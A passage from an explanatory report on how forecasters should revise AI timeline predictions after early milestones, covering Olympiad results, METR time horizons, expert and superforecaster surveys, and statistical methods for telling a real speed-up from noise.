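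Evidence that the task was easy should therefore shrink her update. Suppose experts convince her that she misjudged the task and should have expected it after 2 years and 8 months instead of 4 years. It took 2 years, which is 25% less than the corrected estimate. If nothing else was unusual about the task, general progress has cut waiting times by 25%, and her median for the target is year 12, not year 9.2. If she should have expected the milestone in year 2, her median goes back to year 16.

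The same reasoning applies to effort. If a company built a special system for the task, she should ask when she would have expected the milestone had she known that, and measure her surprise against that date.

Three checks help to separate the explanations:

| | General progress | Easier task | Targeted effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated milestones | Also early | On schedule | On schedule |
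| Older models, tried again on the task | Still fail | Come close | Still fail |
| Similar tasks of the expected difficulty that nobody trained for | Early | On schedule | On schedule, or much weaker |

The Olympiad is a good test case because people argued for all three. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), published before the contest, called medals a "fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how human contestants do, and a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. The paper gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for writing formal proofs, a 70% chance of gold, but almost all of that came from cases in which it would grind through the problems without showing any new ability. It put the chance of AlphaProof showing real creativity at only 5%.

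Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the contest had been easy. OpenAI's and Google's systems solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, had rated those five between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale, and the sixth at 50, which counts as "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. AI systems had previously solved problems rated 30 and 40. Even publicly available models did fairly well on the new problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25 when it could make many attempts and pick the best. So older models came close, and no system solved the one problem that would have required something new. Epoch AI was impressed by the reliability of the winning systems, which had a single submission each and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

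Christiano had allowed for this in 2022. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and doubled that to 8% for gold because one of the four contests would probably be fairly easy. By his definition of "hardest", AI systems failed on that problem in both 2024 and 2025. If an easy set of problems was the most likely way for the bet to come true, learning that the set was easy is a reason to move less than his planned 25% to 40%.

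Effort also affected when the result arrived. Christiano had noted that few people had invested in automated theorem proving and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so a burst of investment could have produced an early result on its own. Google's silver medal in 2024 fits that description fairly well. Willison, a software developer and blogger, recounts that it came from two custom systems, which needed people to translate the problems into formal language and took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 Google used a single model that read the problems as written and finished within the time limit.

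OpenAI went further and claimed that its result owed nothing to narrow methods. Its researcher Alexander Wei attributed the result to a general reasoning model, in an announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. This mattered to some forecasters. In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, TheBayesian (2025) thought Google's gold was hardly news, because the problems were easy and Google's 2024 system might well have won gold too. But TheBayesian was "pretty surprised" that an ordinary reasoning model could do it. A comment on *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* similarly distinguished OpenAI's possibly general system from Google's more specifically engineered one. Both judgements depend heavily on OpenAI's own description of its methods.

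Early progress in software is harder to interpret because developers are always trying to improve their models at it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's estimates for tasks of a few hours depend on about 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, whose topics are public. A developer could train on similar material and lengthen its model's time horizon considerably without making it much better at anything else. Targeted training could therefore explain a jump, but this doesn't show that it did. However, a comment at Transformer, a news site about AI, cites METR's follow-up study as evidence that the exponential trend also holds for some kinds of tasks outside software. If it does, targeted work on coding can't be the whole explanation.

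Greenblatt ran into the same problem in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). By March 2026, he thought AI could manage software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas even when they were about 20 times as long as the tasks it could manage on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of four. He thinks such tasks are special because companies can easily train models on them and because a model can keep testing and correcting its work until it succeeds. A reply to the paper puts more weight on a third reason, that these tasks are easy to split into pieces that need little context.

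In most AI research, by contrast, experiments are often expensive and choosing them takes judgement, which Greenblatt found to be improving more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He still took part of the surprise as evidence of general progress. He also thought that very strong performance on easily checked tasks might speed up AI research directly, so even a narrow advance could bring full automation of that research closer. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

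### Early compared with what?

A forecaster's surprise depends on what she expected, which may be quite different from the past trend. For example, in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Although progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, he lengthened his timeline, lowering his probability that AI could fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

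This is because at the beginning of 2025 he had thought much faster progress was quite plausible. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he could imagine models handling eight-hour tasks by August. They didn't, and the data looked consistent with a single jump in the spring followed by growth closer to the old rate. For AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, the length of the tasks it can handle would now have to double every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance, and even then the remaining steps would probably take too long for a 2029 date.

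The odds in Greenblatt's 2029 forecast fell by a factor of about 1.9. A little of that was baseline movement. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, the seven or eight months since January would have lowered 25% to between 21% and 22%. The rest came from evidence. Greenblatt thought that a year of growth on or above trend made a stall less likely, which was a reason to raise his probability for 2033, but he judged that the missing acceleration outweighed this.

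One reader asked whether a single product was getting too much weight, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 mainly to be cheap to run and kept its strongest work for later. If OpenAI would probably have released much the same model whether or not progress was accelerating, the likelihood ratio was near one, and GPT-5 should have changed the forecast very little. Another reader, replying to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought the faster trend of recent months already reflected easy gains from training on code. On that view, more such gains would keep the trend going without speeding it up again.

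A commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* made the same point earlier in 2025, when the time horizon in METR's results seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every seven. The commenter, who had their own timelines model, thought Kokotajlo was right to slightly lower his 50% probability of AGI by 2027. They kept their own estimate at 20–25% and thought anyone at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

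This can look like three people reading the evidence to suit themselves, but they may agree completely about what it means. Suppose progress has one of three paces, and all three forecasters give AGI by 2027 an 80% chance if the pace is very fast, 25% if it is moderately fast and 5% if it is slow. They also agree that a four-month doubling time is three times as likely under the moderately fast pace as under either of the others. They differ only in how likely they thought each pace was to begin with:

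| | Very fast | Moderately fast | Slow | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 50% | 39% |
| Forecaster 2 | 15% | 40% | 45% | 24% | 25% |
| Forecaster 3 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 10% | 14% |

The result moves everyone towards the moderately fast pace. Forecaster 1 mostly rules out a faster pace, and Forecaster 3 mostly rules out a slower one. Their forecasts end up closer together, although two of them moved in opposite directions. Readers therefore learn little about AI from a headline about someone "lengthening" their timeline unless it also gives the earlier forecast.

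One commenter applied the averaging rule from the previous section to METR's trend. If a forecaster would have lengthened her timeline had the trend put month-long software tasks 20 years away, then some nearer dates must make her shorten it. The trend put them about five years away, so she can reasonably lengthen her timeline only if she had expected an even earlier date.

Carlsmith's limit on how far a forecast can rise also applies to single results. If someone gave a milestone probability p, its arrival can multiply her probability of anything else by at most 1/p. Christiano's 8% allowed a factor of up to 12.5. But at one point before the 2025 Olympiad, traders on Manifold put the chance of an AI gold above 80%. Someone who agreed with them could raise a 25% chance of AGI by 2040 to at most about 31% after AI won gold, because she should already have made most of the update.

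This is also why a second surprise can matter more than the first. When two models beat Greenblatt's expectations in late 2025, he didn't think it meant much, since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. He changed his forecast when the next models beat the expectations he held after seeing the first two. If he had kept measuring against his original forecast, he would have counted the first surprise twice.

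### The steps in order

1. Before the milestone arrives, write down a median and a spread for both the milestone and the target, and decide how far the target would move if the milestone took half as long as expected.
2. When it arrives, divide the actual wait by your own median for it. The historical trend matters only if that was your forecast.
3. Find out why it was early. Replace your median with the one you would have given had you known how easy the task was and how much effort developers would aim at it.
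4. Carry the remaining surprise over to the target with the multiplier r(σ2/σ1). The more of the task's peculiarities you have already corrected for, the closer the multiplier should be to one. If the evidence is a plain yes or no, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio instead.
5. Check whether progress has become faster or only has a head start. For a head start, subtract the time gained, and don't shorten the rest of the wait.
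6. Discard any dates for the target that have already passed, then work out the new median and the probability of arrival by a fixed date.
7. Revise your forecasts for the next milestones in the same way, and measure the next surprise against those.

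## What have forecasters done when AI outran their predictions?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores since 2021, but some have revised their long-range forecasts much more than others. One panel of experts barely changed its forecasts for 2040 after AI exceeded several of its near-term ones. In another survey, researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, although their forecasts for nearer milestones moved by only about a year.

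### The first scored forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting how well AI would do on four benchmarks by the following summer. Two of them tested language models. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the best score on MATH was 50%, when forecasters had expected about 13%, and the best score on MMLU was 67.5%, when they had expected 57%. Both scores fell outside their 90% intervals. AI did worse than they expected on only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could cope with deliberately altered pictures. Steinhardt's own guesses had been even lower than the forecasters'.

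The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, finishing on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Institute scored some of the near-term forecasts in September 2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

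These forecasters already knew that AI had been advancing faster than predicted. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists this among the arguments that teams gave for shorter timelines. Even so, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

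The long-range answers depended heavily on the question. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which suggests around 40% by 2070. But a larger group of superforecasters, surveyed soon after the tournament, gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, under a definition based on AI replacing human labour. If changing the question can cut a probability to a third, a later change of that size isn't good evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

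### A panel that answered twice

The Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's article noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 beat the 2026 forecast by only three, solving five when the experts had in effect expected two. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%.

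The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, were further off. In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to have saturated it by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

In April 2026, the Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon, then an hour and a half, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks, the time horizon had grown by most of the amount that the panel expected over eight months.

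The experts' longer-term forecast for the same test was even more cautious, with a median of 2030 for eight-hour tasks. Together, their two medians imply that the time horizon would double in about seven months during 2026, and that the next doubling would take roughly three years. This reading is rough, since the medians come from separate questions and may belong to different people. But it suggests that many experts expected the trend to slow sharply, whatever happened in 2026.

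How much did the panel's view of the distant future change? In the summer of 2025, and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found these changes in the average rating:

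| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while about 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. So the experts changed their view of 2040 only slightly, even though their near-term forecasts had missed. The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts and closed about half the gap with them. They had started with lower expectations, so the same evidence should have surprised them more.

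We can't make the same comparison for AGI because the Institute didn't ask the panel for a date in 2025. In 2026, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The nearest earlier figures come from the 2022 question about Bostrom. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, and in 2026 they gave it an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2047. Experts gave it 45.5% by 2050 in 2022 and about 40% in 2026. Superforecasters seem to have become much more bullish about AGI, while experts have not. However, the definitions differ, and only 12 to 15 experts answered the 2022 question.

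One of the 2025 questions is also a poor baseline because its answers don't show how likely experts thought each scenario was. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure of it. By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

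The reader also complained that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and the Institute offered no scenario with less progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its answers can be read as probabilities.

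### From 2060 to 2042

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results up to 2023. AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the survey's dates.

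| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2136 (120 years) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted wait until AI could do all tasks fell by more than a third, as did the predicted wait until it could do all occupations. But the same respondents' forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or finding a security flaw, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of those tasks were predicted to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but a general speed-up like the one implied by the long-range forecasts should have shortened the waits by more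 than a year. ChatGPT and the public argument about AI that followed it came between the two surveys. Researchers may have come to see human-level AI as a more realistic prospect without changing their views on specific tasks much.

The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, but the 2023 dates for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They also asked half the respondents when the probability would reach 50%, and the other half what the probability would be by certain years. For all tasks, the first method gave a wait of 17 years and the second gave 34.

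Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of averaging everyone's probabilities. This moved the 2023 survey's date from 2047 to 2073, though he is very unsure whether medians are better. He also found that other people had reported the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the two, far more widely than the date for occupations.

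The December 2024 answers are even more plainly inconsistent. According to Todd, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. But the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence, which should be able to solve such a problem, was 2042.

Wording explains much less of the change between surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have been almost identical in each survey, so most of the effects of wording should cancel out. Grace and colleagues compared only the respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities, and the expected wait still fell from 2022 to 2023 by far more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001). Even the question format that produced longer forecasts gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, which was shorter than the combined forecast in 2022.

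Sampling is harder to rule out, because each survey invites a new set of authors. AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the others, so the expansion probably didn't cause the fall. Sampling may also hide some of the shortening. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since their employers publish less at these venues than they used to. If those researchers expect faster progress and their share of the sample keeps shrinking, the surveys will increasingly understate how far opinion has moved.

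The best check would be to survey the same people again. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2019 with some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecast from the full 2019 survey was 2060. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also notes that the 2019 survey had reworded many questions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a difference of about ten years between two samples as a change in anyone's opinion.

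The fall from 2060 to 2047 probably reflects a real change in what researchers believed, because the method was very similar and the fall was large. The further five-year fall to 2042 is less certain to reflect one. The researchers gave those answers in December 2024, so the survey can't show how they responded to AI developments in 2025 or 2026.

### A date that stayed where it was

Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, had the same median year for "weakly general AI" before and after AI saturated one benchmark after another. Their median was 2028 on 31 October 2022 and 23 August 2028 on 26 July 2026. Over the same period, their median for a more demanding question about general AI moved from 2040 to October 2032.

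If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, the passage of time alone would have moved a 2028 median to about 2032. The first date stayed at 2028, so by that standard the forecasters had shortened their timeline by around four years.

It is still odd that the forecast for the easier milestone didn't move when the forecast for the harder one moved eight years. The likely reason is that the "weakly general" question, like the 2022 tournament, requires one system to pass a fixed list of tests, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. An AI company has little reason to make its best model learn a 1984 video game under the stated conditions. Someone could therefore believe that AI is already capable enough and still expect to wait two years for anyone to demonstrate it. Better benchmark scores soon stop affecting such a forecast, which then depends on whether anyone will run the test.

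### Why one forecaster was too slow

Few forecasters have published an explanation of their own misses. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, did so in October 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and passed 90% in September 2026. He had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his account the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The Institute's figure is 33%. Both predictions were more optimistic than most of the panel's. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three are within his intervals so far and two were much too slow.

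He gives two main reasons. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often landed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but AI stayed on the faster one. Second, he had thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, when early progress is closer to proportional. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points for each further period expects 12% after four more. One who doubles it expects 64%. (Doubling can't continue to the top of the scale, so near 50% it's better to think in odds.)

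Todd thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecast on the time horizon question supports this. If a time horizon of an hour and a half in April 2026 doubled every seven months, METR's long-run rate, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the median expert's answer. Doubling about every four months, the faster rate, would bring it to 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six. If the experts extrapolated, they were still using the old trend a year after Todd had begun to doubt it.

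He concludes more broadly that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He says it would have worked well to assume that whatever the company heads promised in six months would take six to eighteen. That standard is generous, since it allows up to three times as long as promised. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Tripling that time would extend his deadline to the end of 2027.

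The scoring should be discounted a little for two further reasons. First, Todd wrote in October, and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast of an AI score can already have proved too low by October, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Scoring early therefore finds more underestimates than overestimates. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies, for example, may yet prove too high. Second, the misses are closely related. The same few models set the records on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's test, so three forecasts that proved too low may amount to little more than one surprise.

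Even allowing for both points, the forecasts about mathematics underestimated AI. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one, though nobody has formally validated it yet, and by October AI had, in Todd's account, solved hundreds of other open problems. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions whose answers are known and having new ideas. Many sceptics relied on the same distinction, but in mathematics it held AI back for far less time than they expected.

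### Do small updates suit a fast-moving subject?

The best-known research on revising forecasts seems to support a restrained response. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year tournament in which people made more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large revisions.

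The people who moved in small steps owed their advantage to better first forecasts, so their record doesn't show that smaller updates make a forecaster more accurate. Someone who starts near the right answer seldom needs to move far. AI forecasters whose first answers were badly wrong would have stayed wrong for longer if they had moved in small steps.

Small, frequent updates can also add up to a large one. A forecaster who gives AGI by some date a 20% chance and raises the odds by a tenth every month will be at 44% after a year. The LEAP panel gave its view of 2040 only twice in nine months, so one would expect each panelist's change to be larger than a careful forecaster's monthly steps.

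News about AI also often arrives all at once, when a company releases a model, whereas on many geopolitical questions news comes in gradually and the passing of time resolves much of the remaining uncertainty. After a result with a likelihood ratio of three, a forecaster at 20% should move to 43% that day. If she spreads the change over a year because good forecasters move in small steps, she can predict each of her later revisions, which breaks the averaging rule.

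The tournament's questions have been resolved, so the researchers could check which forecasting habits worked. No one can yet do this for forecasts of AGI by 2050. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, or to forecasts over decades. The advice to revisit a forecast often is the part of the research most likely to carry over, but the right size for each revision depends on the evidence.

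### Could the experts have been right to move so little?

A panellist might reply that her mistake about benchmarks has little to do with AGI, which LEAP defines as covering every mainly non-physical occupation. She could have learned that training on easily checked problems in mathematics and programming works better than she thought, and still expect most other work to be as hard to automate as before.

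The record gives her some support. As Todd says, most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People who underestimated progress on benchmarks still judged the economy correctly, which should have been difficult if benchmark scores were a close guide to economic change.

But AI also beat forecasts on measures other than tests. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. These misses were much smaller than the one on FrontierMath, which fits the idea that AI is moving faster on benchmarks than elsewhere. Still, forecasters underestimated AI here too, on measures closer to LEAP's definition of AGI.

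We can also work out how weak the connection between FrontierMath and AGI would have to be to justify leaving an AGI forecast almost unchanged. AI reached roughly the FrontierMath score that Todd had predicted for 2030 in about a fifth of the time he had allowed. Suppose someone shared his forecast in August 2025 and had a median of 2050 for AGI, 25 years away. If she carries even 20% of this surprise over to AGI, the multiplier from the previous section shortens the wait to about 18 years and moves her median to 2043. To keep her median within two years of 2050, she can carry over only about 5%. That could be reasonable if she thinks the methods that raised FrontierMath scores will help with little else. But most of the panel had expected even slower progress on FrontierMath than Todd, so their surprise was larger, and they would need an even weaker connection to justify keeping their AGI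 forecasts.

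## How can a real speed-up be told from noise or a changed measure?

When AI models reach several scores earlier than forecast, a forecaster has to decide whether AI is improving faster or she has just seen a few good models in a row. If she knows the old rate of improvement well, she can detect a doubling within months. In practice, she has few models to go on, the tests change, and companies keep their newest models private. Anthropic's scores have very probably risen faster since October 2025, perhaps 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before. How much of the speed-up was caused by AI itself can't be determined from public evidence.

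### One line or two

The simplest test compares two descriptions of the same scores. One is a straight line, and the other is two straight lines joined at a break date:

score = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − c)

Here t is time, a is the score at the start, b is the old yearly rate, c is the break date and d is the change in the rate. Before the break, the last term is zero. The forecaster wants to know whether d is larger than the scatter of individual models could produce. Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is not enough to show a speed-up.

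Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 1.25 points a month, so it reaches two standard deviations (4 points) after a little over three months. This assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. If she estimated it from nine models, released one a quarter over two years, her error grows as she extends the line, and she has to wait longer:

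| Time until the gap reaches two standard deviations | She knows the old trend exactly | She estimated it from nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate doubles | 3.2 months | 4 months |
| The rate rises by 40% | 8 months | 12 months |

A single high score can't show that the slope has changed, because it may be a one-off jump. After a jump, later models stay about the same distance above the old trend line, whereas after a speed-up the distance keeps growing.

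The test is also valid only if the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the scores. If the rate never changed and she tests one date fixed in advance at the usual 5% level, she will still find a change one time in 20. If she tries every date in the middle 70% of a long series and keeps the most statistically significant one, she will find a change about one time in six, because scatter always makes some stretch of a series look steeper than the rest. To get back to one in 20, she should require a change of about 2.5 standard errors instead of 2. The problem gets worse if she also chooses among companies, benchmarks and types of model.

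She can avoid this by taking the date from something other than the scores, such as the release of a new kind of model, or by testing each description on data that she didn't use to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the second approach with four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and compared how well they predicted the data left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

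### Keeping a running sum

To notice a change as it happens, a forecaster can use a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). For each new model, she works out how many standard deviations its score lies above the old trend, subtracts a small allowance (usually 0.5), and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. She declares a speed-up when the total passes a threshold chosen beforehand. Ordinary scatter mostly cancels out, while a run of moderately high scores adds up.

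With a low threshold she catches a speed-up sooner but has more false alarms. Here is the trade-off for the same invented index, if one model comes out each month. The delays follow the average path of the scores and leave out scatter:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay if the rate doubles | Delay if it rises by 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 years | 3 months | 6 months |
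| 4 | 28 years | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 5 months | 8 months |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 makes false alarms nine times rarer and delays her detection of a sustained speed-up by only a month or two, so she has little reason to use the lower threshold to detect one.

But the table again assumes that she knows the old trend. If her estimate of the old rate is too low by one point a year, each new model will sit a little further above her line, and a threshold of 4 will give a false alarm in just over two years. An error of that size is typical for an estimate based on nine models. She could keep re-estimating the old trend to avoid this, but a slow acceleration would then become part of her baseline.

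### A break in 2024, and none since

The best-supported speed-up in a public data series is in Epoch AI's capabilities index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024. After that, the best available score rose by about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

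The public frontier has sped up once, in 2024, and its rate has been steady since. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. Someone who compares 2026 with 2022 and concludes that AI has just accelerated is seeing the 2024 speed-up. If their forecast already used the faster rate, they have no reason to update on it again.

### Three doubling times from one series

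METR's time horizon is harder to interpret, because the growth rate depends heavily on the start date the analyst chooses. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update (METR, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Going from five-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, takes five doublings, which would take 2.7 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.2 years at the fastest.

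Part of the difference is real if progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI's index suggests. In that case, a line fitted to the whole period averages the old and new rates and underestimates the current one. But a line fitted only to recent models uses fewer data points, so a couple of unusually good models can make it too steep. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same update, notes that METR's original report suggested a doubling time of three to five months based on only six data points. The update made that faster rate more credible. Even so, the analysis predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' spending on computing and can't keep expanding as quickly. If so, the 89-day trend reflects a temporary boost, and forecasters shouldn't extend it for long.

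METR had also changed the test by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and it warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so nobody can compare the old and new tests over the whole period. The safest way to rule out an effect of the new tasks is to run the old models on them and compare slopes within a single version of the test.

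In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. If the whole cut fell at the end of a two-year window, it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93, a far smaller effect than that of the choice of starting date.

### Near the top of the test

METR's series can't reveal a speed-up in 2026 because the best models are too close to the limit of the test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people need for just five of them and used estimates for the rest.

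A simplified version of the test shows what goes wrong. Suppose it has 31 long tasks, each of which takes a person 16 hours, and that every doubling of a model's time horizon doubles its odds of success on a given task. A model with a 16-hour horizon solves about 15 or 16 of them. Each further doubling then adds fewer successes:

| Time horizon | Expected successes out of 31 | Gain from the last doubling |
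| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | 15.5 | |
| 32 hours | 20.7 | 5.2 |
| 64 hours | 24.8 | 4.1 |
| 128 hours | 27.6 | 2.8 |
| 256 hours | 29.2 | 1.6 |

Luck alone moves these results by about two tasks either way. By the last row, a doubling changes the result by less than that, so even rapid growth would look like a noisy plateau. Flat scores near the top of a test are therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed.

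METR's researchers have acknowledged the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented their November evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they added in the full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 used evidence not available from public tests. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, internal surveys and Anthropic's own forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly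 for data analysis.

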